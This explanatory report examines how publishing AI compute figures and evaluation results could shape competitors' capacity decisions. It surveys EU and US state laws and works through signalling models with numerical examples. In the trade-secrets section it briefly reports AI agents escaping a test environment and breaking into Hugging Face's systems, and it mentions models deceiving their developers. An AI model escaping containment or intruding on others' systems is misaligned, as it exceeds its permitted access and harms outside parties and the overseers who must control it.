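# Effects of mandatory disclosure of AI compute and evaluation results on competitors

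## How a published number can change what competitors do

Mandatory public disclosure is a legal duty to publish information. For AI developers, the duty may cover training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It may also cover evaluation results, a model's measured performance on tests of capability or safety. Lawmakers want these numbers to inform the public and regulators. Competitors can read them too, and a developer that expects this may change what it does before it publishes.

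On 26 March 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, to write transparency rules for large general-purpose AI models. The rules would have to cover "the computational power used to train and operate" a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. The FTC would decide which items to publish on a website and which to keep within the agency. Developers could redact what they must to protect security or public safety or to comply with federal law, but the bill does not list trade secrets as a reason for redaction. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies the bill is aimed at. The bill is not law, and later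 in 2026 ten House members were still asking their leaders to fast-track it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*.

Suppose the FTC makes the compute figures public, and a developer posts how much computing power it used last year to train its models and answer users' requests. A rival deciding how much data-centre capacity to build for next year sees that the figure is higher than it expected. The rival might conclude that the developer can run its models cheaply and will soon sell much more, which would give the rival a reason to build less. The developer can anticipate this, so it has a reason to want a high figure.

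AI companies already compare their computing capacity with their rivals' without a disclosure law. In April 2026 OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic ended the year with 1.4, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* "That gap matters because compute is now a product constraint," OpenAI wrote. Anthropic replied that it was making its "most significant compute commitment to date" (quoted in Tangermann, *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*). OpenAI was trying to attract investors, so its estimate of Anthropic's capacity may be unreliable. The two statements show that both companies care how large they look, but they don't prove that either company changed its building plans.

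### Who reads a disclosure

A disclosure can reach the regulator, the public and competitors. Confidential reporting, a legal duty to give information to a regulator that does not publish it, would be enough for the regulator. Some laws require both publication and confidential reporting. Under California's frontier AI law, developers publish a transparency report, and the largest also send summaries of certain risk assessments to a state office, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

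"Americans deserve to know how these systems are built," says Mike Lawler, one of the House bill's three sponsors, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor requested, points out that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm from a technology. A regulator with a small staff would miss some of that harm if it kept the disclosures confidential.

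A developer that publishes a number for its customers also reveals it to its competitors. Bommasani and colleagues expect that when companies publish their safety measures and outsiders verify them, weak practices will stand out and developers will face a "race to the top". To protect trade secrets, they propose that companies publish what competitors already know and give sensitive commercial information to the government, provided that it can keep the information secure. This rule is sensible, but legislators cannot easily find out what competitors already know. OpenAI, for example, had an estimate of Anthropic's capacity to one decimal place, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was a good one.

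Reporting compute to a regulator in confidence limits who sees the figures, but competitors could still learn them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a regulator's compute reports would attract spies, and that staff who move between the regulator and competing firms could take knowledge with them.

### What a competitor can do with the number

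Companies' main complaint about disclosure is that it could help competitors copy them. California's law on training data, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of the datasets they used. Industry groups fear that too much detail would let competitors reverse-engineer a training strategy, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*. The developer xAI sued over the law in December 2025, and Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013* describes its complaint that the state is forcing companies to reveal proprietary datasets. Outsiders can't easily judge how much a company would lose. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper on why firms stay silent, treats the firm itself as the best judge of what disclosure would cost, because the cost depends on factors such as how easily others can replicate its technology and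 how firmly it holds its customers. A compute total alone reveals far less about how to reproduce a model than a list of datasets does.

Competitors can also use published numbers to coordinate. Companies that sell the same thing would all earn more if they all limited their output, but each is tempted to produce more. Regular capacity figures would let them monitor one another without meeting.

The most important use of a published compute figure here is to infer a rival's costs. A private cost is a firm's cost of producing one more unit, known to the firm but not to its rivals. For an AI developer, a unit might be a million words of model output, and much of the cost of producing it is computing. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised its projected compute bill by more than $250 billion between two presentations to investors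 in the same year. Anyone who knows how much compute a company uses can begin to estimate what it spends. Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that if a developer revealed the compute used to train a model, rivals would learn how much they would need to invest to match it.

A compute figure reveals only part of a developer's costs, because it shows how much computing was used but not the developer's discounts on chips and electricity. Training is also a one-off expense that does not rise when the developer serves another customer. Training compute therefore bears on the private cost of serving customers only indirectly, for instance because bigger models take more computing to run. The compute used to operate a model reveals more about that cost, and the House bill would cover it as well.

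It is also unclear how a rival should interpret a large compute figure. A developer may have used a lot of compute because it gets compute cheaply, or because its methods are wasteful. Evaluation results help distinguish these cases, since a high score achieved with modest compute suggests efficiency. The rest of the argument assumes the simpler interpretation, that higher output means lower costs, and is weaker where rivals would not draw that conclusion.

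### Why a rival's belief is worth money

Economists usually study this problem with a model of quantity competition, also called Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. The model is a reasonable first approximation for companies that must commit to data centres well before they sell the output, but it is less accurate when firms have idle capacity and compete by cutting prices.

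In this model the firms' quantities are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm produces more, its rival's best response is to produce less. This is because extra output from developer A lowers the price, so the last few units developer B planned to sell are no longer worth making.

For example, suppose the price is 120 minus the total quantity that A and B produce. B's cost is 30 per unit, and everyone knows it. B earns the price minus 30 on each unit, so its profit is greatest when it produces half of (90 − A's quantity). B therefore makes one fewer unit for every two extra units it expects A to produce.

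Under full information, B also knows A's cost. If that cost is 30, the two firms are alike and each produces 30 units. The price is 60 and each earns 900. If A's cost is 18, A's best quantity is half of (102 − B's quantity). Solving this together with B's rule gives 38 units for A and 26 for B, at a price of 56. B therefore produces four fewer units when A's cost is lower, even though B's own business is the same in both cases.

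A would benefit if B made that four-unit cut even when A's cost was high. Suppose A's cost is 30 but B believes it is 18, and so produces 26 units. A's best reply is to produce 32, which brings the price to 62. A then earns 1,024, nearly 14% more than the 900 it would earn if B knew its true cost. If A's cost is 18 but B believes it is 30, the mistake instead lowers A's profit from 1,444 to 1,296.

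| A's true cost | Cost B believes A has | B produces | A produces | Price | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 900 |
| 30 | 18 | 26 | 32 | 62 | 1,024 |
| 18 | 18 | 26 | 38 | 56 | 1,444 |
| 18 | 30 | 30 | 36 | 54 | 1,296 |

A low-cost producer wants its rival to know its true costs, while a high-cost one wants to pass for low-cost. Neither can convince its rival by announcing a low cost, because both would make the same announcement and the rival would ignore it. A published quantity is more credible because producing more than one would otherwise choose costs money. Economists call this a signal, meaning an observable choice from which others infer something they cannot see. A developer can send a misleading signal without lying, because it did use the compute it reports and an auditor would find the figure accurate.

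In a separating equilibrium, A would choose a different quantity at each of its two possible costs, so B can infer the cost from the quantity and produces 30 or 26 accordingly. In a pooling equilibrium, A would choose the same quantity at either cost, so B learns nothing about the cost. If B thought the two costs equally likely, it would then produce 28.

A separating equilibrium can hurt A even though B ends up with the right belief. To prove that its costs are low, A may have to produce more than it would in private, enough that a high-cost producer would not find it worthwhile to copy. The signalling distortion is the gap between the quantity a firm chooses when rivals can see it and the quantity it would choose if they could not.

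Publication also has an information effect, which is the change in profits and consumer benefit that comes only from rivals knowing the true cost. This effect would remain even if A never adjusted its conduct. In this example, averaged over the two possible costs, A's profit is 7 higher and B's is 4 higher when B knows A's cost than when B always produces 28, while buyers lose 2.5. The net gain is small, at 8.5 on a total of nearly 3,900. The signs can differ under other assumptions. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) analyzes a quantity-competition model in which more precise public information can lower firms' profits if each firm's output responds strongly enough to its rivals'.

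Totals of this kind measure welfare, which is consumer benefit plus profits plus public revenue, minus harm to third parties. The example has no taxes and no such harm. AI policy has to account for harm to third parties, since a model's misuse may hurt people who never bought anything from its developer.

### What the evidence has to settle

Publication distorts a developer's conduct if the developer acts differently when competitors can see its numbers than it would if only a regulator could. If a developer builds more after a disclosure law takes effect, that alone is weak evidence of distortion, because demand for AI may have grown in the same months. A large distortion doesn't necessarily mean a large loss either. Firms that compete on quantity produce too little from the buyers' point of view, so a developer that overproduces to impress its rival may benefit its customers. *Reputation,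 Disclosure, and the Scope of Entry* (2025), which models an established firm facing possible newcomers, separates the value of information from the value of the conduct that information induces. In that model, a weaker firm may imitate a stronger one at a private loss, and the extra output can raise total surplus. Whether the same holds for AI depends a good deal on how much harm comes with the extra output.

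If publication causes a loss, changing safety stringency, which is how demanding a safety rule is, might correct it. A tougher rule might help if publication leads developers to build too much, and a lighter one might help if it leads them to build too little. A model can represent stringency as a fee on each unit, a fixed compliance cost or a cap on quantity.

But the regulator may not know the developers' costs either. *Inequality-Aware Regulation* (2026) models a regulator in that position. In the model, higher quality requirements either leave low-cost firms with extra profit or make a firm more likely to shut down. Safety rules are also meant to limit harm, so a regulator that loosens one to restore competition should be sure that the benefit is worth the added risk.

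## What AI laws make public and what only regulators see

A developer's compute figure can affect competitors only if they can see it. As of December 2026, no AI law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires developers to publish how much compute they used to train a model. The EU collects the figure in confidence, and the three US states ask only whether it exceeds a threshold. More information about evaluation results becomes public, because all three states have passed laws that require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

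In the table below, "redactable" means that a developer must publish the item but may remove trade secrets. The signalling mechanism requires publication, so it can operate only on items marked public or redactable, or where readers can infer something about compute from a published report.

| Item | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California and New York | Illinois | US order of 2023 (revoked) |
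|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a model | Confidential | Not required | Not required | No specific duty |
| Capacity of computing clusters | Not required | Not required | Not required | Confidential |
| Whether a model is above the compute threshold | Public list, redactable | Sometimes implied by a published report | Sometimes implied by a published report | Confidential |
| Risk and evaluation results at release | Confidential, with some redactable summaries | Redactable summary | Redactable summary | Confidential |
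| Risks from internal use | No separate duty | Confidential | Confidential | No separate duty |
| Safety incidents | Confidential | Confidential, with anonymous totals | Confidential, with anonymous totals | Not required |
| Independent audit report | Not required | Not required | Redactable, from 2028 | Not required |
| Summary of training data | Public | Public in California, under a separate law | Not required | Not required |

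### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine them began a year later. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, a developer must record the compute and time it used for training and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm, and the documentation must also include evaluation results.

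Article 78, the confidentiality rule, requires officials to protect trade secrets and to ask only for data they strictly need. It also allows the EU to share information with governments outside the bloc that sign confidentiality agreements (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Sharing would help safety agencies work together but would also increase the number of people who could leak a figure.

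The public gets less information than regulators do. Developers must publish a summary of the content they trained on, but the Commission's template lets them give the amount of data in broad bands. This helps keep training compute confidential. For many language models, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a rival that knew the parameter count and the exact token count could estimate the compute figure that Article 78 protects.

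Independent experts drafted a code of practice for the Act, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply. Under its documentation form, signatories give the compute figure to regulators but not to the companies that build products on the model. Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk also send the AI Office a report on each model. They publish a summary of that report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. Whether rivals see any evaluation results under EU law therefore depends a good deal on what the developer considers necessary.

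### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called it a "very light-touch approach" intended to carry out the recommendations of the state's expert report on frontier AI.

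California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. When they release such a model, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The report's required contents do not include a compute figure, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law.

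A summary of results doesn't have to contain scores. A developer could report that its model stayed below the danger level for biological weapons without saying how close it came. A rival would learn something about the model's abilities from that, but very little about the developer's costs.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish information about a model only when they make it available to outsiders. For models used internally, large developers send a summary of the risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from the public-records law. Rivals therefore learn nothing through SB 53 about unreleased models, which may matter more to their plans than models already on sale.

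New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced much of the act with text from California's law, so the two laws now require developers to publish almost the same information. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to file an ownership statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's running costs. The regulator may consider further reporting or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). That might allow New York to demand compute figures without passing another law.

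The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. It is the first in the US to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. A developer must post a redacted copy of each audit and a summary of its findings within 30 days of receiving it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

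The Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets auditors read the unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid them to take notes or remove anything. The state receives the redacted audit report, so an auditor can check a claim that depends on a trade secret without the secret reaching the state or the public. The bill also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that outsiders can verify claims about models. This would also make it easy for rivals to compare results across the industry.

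All three states let a developer redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. It has little financial reason to limit its redactions. In New York, the maximum penalty for a first failure to publish a compliant document is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million.

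A developer with a right to redact can still signal, because it chooses whether to redact. Suppose a law required developer A in the earlier two-firm example to publish a document proving its cost, but allowed redactions. If A's cost is low, it earns 1,444 when B knows this and 1,369 when B is unsure and produces 28 units. A low-cost A would therefore publish the document unredacted, and B would take a redaction as evidence of a high cost. Redactions in real reports are harder to interpret because a developer may have made them for security reasons.

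### Federal law in the United States

A federal reporting duty for AI developers lasted a little over a year. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told developers to report to the government on training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

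Firms in the Cournot model choose a quantity, and a cluster's capacity is closer to that quantity than the compute used to train one AI model is. The 2023 order therefore covered the more relevant number, but it gave competitors no access to it.

Congress has not replaced the order. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), published on 2 December, reports that states are still making their own rules because there is no comprehensive federal law. The House bill that would let the FTC publish compute figures is still a proposal, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

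The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill from July 2026, would follow the states more closely. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version would require transparency reports, annual audits with a redacted report made public, and a public registry of developers. All developers could redact trade secrets from their transparency reports.

That version would also have barred states from adding their own duties in these areas. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes, and that the new version would require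 disclosures about AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If developers had to publish these disclosures, rivals might learn how quickly a developer's research costs were falling.

The federal government could still override the state laws. A Senate draft from September would replace them and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A December 2025 executive order also directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

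### Why one model has several compute figures

If a law did make developers publish their training compute, rivals would still need to know what each developer had counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes several kinds of work that a narrow count leaves out. A developer may train a large "teacher" model and then use it to train the model it sells (distillation). It may also use compute to prepare training data, or train several versions of a model and keep only the best.

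A hypothetical developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's final training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are later rounds of training that shape how the model behaves. It also uses 3 × 10²⁵ on a teacher model and 5 × 10²⁵ on versions it discards. Counting only the final run gives 6 × 10²⁵. Adding the later rounds, which California's definition explicitly includes, gives 8 × 10²⁵, still below the state's threshold. Counting everything, as Casper and colleagues recommend, gives 1.6 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

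California's law lists what the compute count "shall include" but does not say that the list is complete, so what else counts is open to argument. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act also names the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that a model produces. The same model can therefore have a larger compute figure under the EU act than under California's law.

A model's compute figure also depends on when it is reported. California adds fine-tuning to the total whenever it happens, so the figure can grow after release. Its law applies to developers as soon as they start training a model they intend to take past the compute threshold. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's threshold. A regulator may therefore see a forecast of a model's compute, and the public may see a partial total some months later.

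Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how misleading a narrow count can be. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, but this figure left out the cost of R1, the model used to teach V3. They also criticize guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for letting developers leave discarded versions out of the count.

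The main concern is that developers will undercount compute, either to escape regulation or to make a model look cheap to develop. A developer that wants to discourage a rival from building data centres may instead prefer to count as much as possible, since a larger figure suggests that it will sell more. In both cases, the developer can easily change the figure without changing how much compute it uses, so a rival that understands the accounting should give the figure little weight.

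To prevent this, Casper and colleagues propose that developers justify each estimate and exemption in an itemized report that an auditor can check. They would exempt free, openly available models and data from other developers. They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that developers have no reason to avoid safety testing. The itemized report would make the total more credible. But if competitors could read it, they would see how the developer divides its compute among data, training and failed experiments, which is probably more useful to them than the total.

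Even when all compute is counted, two developers with the same total can have spent very different amounts of money. Data that people write costs money but uses no compute, as Casper and colleagues note, whereas machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute.

### What a threshold reveals

Rivals can infer roughly how much compute a developer uses from its place on a public list, even when nobody publishes a figure. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A model on that list has probably crossed the EU's compute threshold, although the Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds. In the US, the FRONTIER Act's registry would name developers that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations or are training one.

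The state transparency reports are weaker evidence. A developer can put the required facts in a system card, a technical document that many companies release with their models anyway. A rival that sees the card can't be sure that the law required it.

A list matters less once all the leading developers are on it. If A and B are both far above the threshold, B cannot tell from the list whether A's cost is 18 or 30. A newcomer's first appearance is more informative because it shows that the company could pay for a very large training run and was willing to take on the legal duties that come with it.

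The thresholds may also change. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions, and one consideration is whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. A definition that outsiders can verify would also let competitors check one another more reliably.

### The argument over trade secrets

The most specific warning about competitive harm comes from Sastry and colleagues, who say compute figures would show rivals how much it would cost to match a model. In the California expert report, Bommasani and colleagues expect transparency to advance competition, and the legislature repeated this claim in the opening findings of SB 53.

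The two positions are more similar than they seem. Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency would help consumers and policymakers make more informed decisions. Their examples of areas that need more transparency include data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release and effects after release, but not compute. They also propose that only the government receive sensitive commercial information, which would include a compute figure that rivals could not otherwise estimate.

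The expected "race to the top" would come from outsiders comparing safety practices. In the earlier two-firm example, by contrast, letting rivals compare costs left buyers slightly worse off.

Arnold and Llerena make the strongest case for letting competitors read at least some disclosures. People at rival companies are among the few who understand an AI incident well enough to find what the developer missed. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI voluntarily published a summary, and outside experts asked how hard the escape had been and how quickly the company had noticed. Many of the questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

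The state laws might not have produced that summary. They define four kinds of reportable incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach meets this test. Even when a report is mandatory, it can contain little more than a date and a short description, and the company submits it to the state confidentially. Arnold and Llerena add that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

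Arnold and Llerena accept that leaks of intellectual property are a real concern, and they want clear confidentiality rules. For incidents, their position conflicts little with that of Sastry and colleagues, because an account of how a safety test went wrong reveals little about what a developer pays to serve its customers. A law could require developers to publish such accounts and still keep compute figures confidential. It is harder to split evaluation results into public and confidential parts, because the same score shows the public how dangerous a model could be and shows rivals how capable it is. A rival that also has a good estimate of the compute behind the model can judge how efficient the developer has become.

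## Theory: how a firm distorts a published quantity to appear low-cost

Economists have studied a firm's incentive to look low-cost since the early 1980s, first for prices and then for quantities. Their models can be used to calculate how far a firm will distort either one to convince a rival that its costs are low, and whether this harms the public.

### From low prices to high output

The theory began with limit pricing, in which a monopolist keeps its prices low to discourage other companies from entering its market. It isn't obvious why this would work, because a newcomer cares about the price after it enters, and the monopolist can change its price at any time. Roberts and Milgrom (1982), in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, argue that a low price can't deter a rational newcomer that already knows everything relevant about the monopolist. But a newcomer that doesn't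 know the monopolist's costs can treat the price as evidence of them. A monopolist with low costs would charge less anyway, so a low price suggests a tough competitor.

Limit pricing may still fail to keep anyone out. Roberts and Milgrom find that, compared with a case where the newcomer knows the monopolist's costs, the chance of entry can be lower, the same, or even higher. It is the same when the price reveals the cost exactly, because the newcomer then decides as if it had known the cost. The monopolist still has to charge the low price, because the newcomer would take a higher one as a sign of high costs.

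Output can reveal information in the same way. Gal-Or (1987), in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, studied a market in which one firm, the leader, chooses its output first and a follower sees it before choosing its own. The leader normally has an advantage because it can commit to a large output, which leads the follower to produce less. But in Gal-Or's model the leader knows more about demand, and the follower would infer from a large output that demand is strong. The leader therefore produces less to make demand look weak. The follower works out the true demand anyway and often ends up better off than the leader.

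The leader can often earn less than the follower. *On the Unique D1 Equilibrium in the Stackelberg Model with Asymmetric Information* (Janssen and Maasland, 1997) solves a version of Gal-Or's model exactly, and in that solution the leader earns less whenever demand is more than about 9% below the highest level the follower thought possible. A firm whose secret is its cost has the opposite incentive, to produce more, but it too may give up profit to persuade a rival that ends up with the correct belief.

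George Mailath (1989) modelled two firms that signal their costs to each other at the same time. The firms set prices, and each raises its price to look high-cost so that its rival will keep prices high too. Mester (1992) built on this work in *Perpetual Signalling with Imperfectly Correlated Costs*. According to *Output Signaling in Oligopoly* (Sweeting, Tao and Wang, 2024), she proved that signalling makes such firms produce more when they choose quantities instead of prices.

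The study closest to a disclosure law is Spector (2021), *Market share transparency, signaling and welfare*. It models two firms whose costs are private information and who compete in quantities for two periods. Spector compares outcomes when the firms can and can't see each other's market share after the first period. In the model, publishing market shares raises the combined benefit to buyers and firms. Buyers alone may gain or lose, but they gain if the possible costs are close together. The calculations leave out harm to third parties, which is the main reason for regulating AI developers.

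### A worked example

The following example is simpler than Spector's because only one firm has a secret, but it also includes harm to third parties. Its numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not describe any real company.

In period 1, developer A is the only seller and must by law publish its output. In period 2, developer B enters and the two compete in quantities. The price in each period is 100 minus total output. B's cost is 32 per unit, and everyone knows it. A's cost is either 18 or 30 per unit, with equal odds, and only A knows which.

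It is easiest to start with period 2, because A needs to know what B's belief is worth before it can decide how much to spend on changing it. A's profit is greatest when it produces half of (100 − A's cost − B's output). B's is greatest when it produces half of (68 − the output it expects from A). B doesn't know A's cost, so it forecasts A's output from the cost it expects A to have. Solving the two rules together gives:

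B's output = (100 − 2 × 32 + the cost B expects A to have) / 3

B therefore produces 18 units if it believes A's cost is low and 22 if it believes A's cost is high. If B has learned nothing, it expects A's cost to be 24 and produces 20. A knows its own cost and can predict B's output, so it chooses its best reply. The table shows every case.

| A's true cost | Cost B expects | B produces | A produces | Price | A's profit in period 2 |
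|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 32 | 50 | 1,024 |
| 18 | 24 | 20 | 31 | 49 | 961 |
| 18 | 30 | 22 | 30 | 48 | 900 |
| 30 | 18 | 18 | 26 | 56 | 676 |
| 30 | 24 | 20 | 25 | 55 | 625 |
| 30 | 30 | 22 | 24 | 54 | 576 |

If firm A has high costs, it earns 676 when B mistakes it for a low-cost firm and 576 when B knows the truth, so it gains 100 by passing as low-cost. If A has low costs, it earns 1,024 when B recognizes this and 900 when B thinks its costs are high, so it gains 124 from being recognized.

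In period 1, A is a monopolist. If nobody could see its output, it would produce half of (100 − its cost), which is 41 units at the low cost and 35 at the high one. Its profit would be 1,681 or 1,225. Producing any other amount reduces its profit by the square of the difference. For example, a high-cost A that produces 41 units instead of 35 loses 6² = 36 in profit.

Once the law makes A publish its output, an output of 41 no longer shows that A is low-cost, because a high-cost A could copy it, giving up 36 in period 1 to gain 100 in period 2. A low-cost A must therefore produce enough to make copying not worthwhile, so (output − 35)² must be at least 100. The smallest such output is 45.

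A low-cost A is willing to produce 45. The four extra units reduce its period 1 profit by 4² = 16, but being recognized as low-cost raises its period 2 profit by 124. It earns 1,665 + 1,024 = 2,689, compared with 1,681 + 900 = 2,581 if it produced 41 and B took it for high-cost. A high-cost A earns 1,225 + 576 = 1,801 if it produces 35 and B learns its true cost. If it produced 45 and fooled B, it would earn 1,125 + 676 = 1,801. It is therefore indifferent at exactly 45, and the usual convention is that it then doesn't copy the low-cost firm.

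The signal works because producing 45 reduces a high-cost A's profit by 100 but a low-cost A's by only 16. A monopolist with a cost of 10 would choose 45 in private, so a low-cost A that produces 45 is acting as if its cost were even lower than it is. B isn't misled, because it knows that A is exaggerating and by how much.

Firm A can't prove that its costs are low by producing unusually little. If its costs were high, it would not copy an output below 25. But if its costs were low, it would lose 16² = 256 by producing 25, which is more than the 124 it would gain.

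### Why B should accept 45 as proof

The calculation so far assumes that B treats 45 as proof of a low cost and anything less as a sign of a high one. If B instead accepted nothing below 48 as proof, a low-cost A would still produce 48, since it would go as high as 52 if it had to. B might also expect A to produce 41 at either cost, and treat any other output as a sign of high cost. B would then learn nothing from seeing 41 and would produce 20. A high-cost A would prefer this pooling equilibrium, because it would earn 1,189 + 625 = 1,814 instead of 1,801.

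To choose between these outcomes, economists usually apply the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. When B sees an output it didn't expect, it should ask which kind of firm could gain from choosing it. Suppose B expects 41 and sees 45. A high-cost A would earn 1,801 even if B took it for low-cost, less than the 1,814 it would earn by staying at 41. A low-cost A would earn 2,689 if B believed it, up from 2,642. Only a low-cost A could gain, so B should conclude that A's cost is low. A low-cost A can predict this and will produce 45, so the criterion rules out the pooling equilibrium.

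The same argument rules out the sceptical B. A high-cost A can't gain by producing more than 45, so B has no good reason to wait for 48. This leaves one equilibrium, in which a low-cost A produces 45 and a high-cost A produces 35. Spector applies this criterion to his model and also finds a single equilibrium, in which output reveals cost.

With more than two possible costs, economists often need a stricter test called D1. When B sees an unexpected output, D1 requires it to rule out any type of firm that had less reason to choose that output than another type did. Janssen and Maasland show that only one equilibrium of their demand model passes D1, and that this equilibrium reveals everything the leader knows.

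To apply these tests, B has to know A's two possible costs, work out what each type of A would earn in situations that never arise, and trust that A has done the same. Managers with only a rough estimate of a rival's costs could easily interpret the rival's output differently.

### Who wants publication

If A's output stayed confidential, B would produce 20 units in period 2, and A would earn 2,642 over the two periods if its cost was low and 1,850 if it was high. Under the law, A earns 2,689 if its cost is low and 1,801 if it is high. Publication therefore raises a low-cost developer's profit by 47 and reduces a high-cost developer's by 49, so a developer that had to take a position on the law before it knew its cost would be almost indifferent.

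If publication were voluntary and A could publish a number that B trusts, B would take silence as a sign of high cost, as it would a redaction, so a disclosure law would change nothing in this example. Such a law matters when a company's own claims are not credible and an audit or a penalty for false statements would make them credible, or when firms have some other reason to stay silent.

Voluntary publication works differently when the leader's private information is about demand. In Matsuno (2024), *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage*, the leader can choose whether to publish its production plan, and it publishes only when demand is weak. When demand is strong, it would have to cut output drastically to convince the follower that demand is weak, so it prefers not to publish. A law requiring publication would remove that option.

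### Dividing the change in welfare

Publication changes A's output in period 1 and B's output in period 2. Only the change in A's output involves distortion, so it helps to calculate the two changes separately.

The table shows the information effect in period 2, averaged over A's two possible costs.

| Period 2 | B does not know A's cost | B knows A's cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's profit | 793 | 800 | +7 |
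| B's profit | 400 | 404 | +4 |
| Buyers' benefit | 1,156.5 | 1,154 | −2.5 |
| Total | 2,349.5 | 2,358 | +8.5 |

Profits rise because each firm sells more when it earns more per unit. When A's cost is low, B produces 18 units instead of 20, so A raises its output from 31 to 32. When A's cost is high, the price is higher, so B produces 22 units and A cuts its output from 25 to 24. Buyers lose a little because total output varies less. It is 50 or 46 units when B knows A's cost, compared with 51 or 45 when B doesn't. The average is 48 either way, but buyers gain more from an increase in output than they lose from an equal decrease.

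The changes are the same as in the earlier two-firm example, where the price was 120 minus total output. In models of this kind, the information effect depends on how much A's cost might vary, not on the size of the market. Spector's formulas give the same figure for the gain. When both firms' costs are private, the gain is 17/36 of the variance of each firm's cost. The variance here is 36, so the gain would be 17 if both costs were private. Only one is, so the gain is half that, or 8.5.

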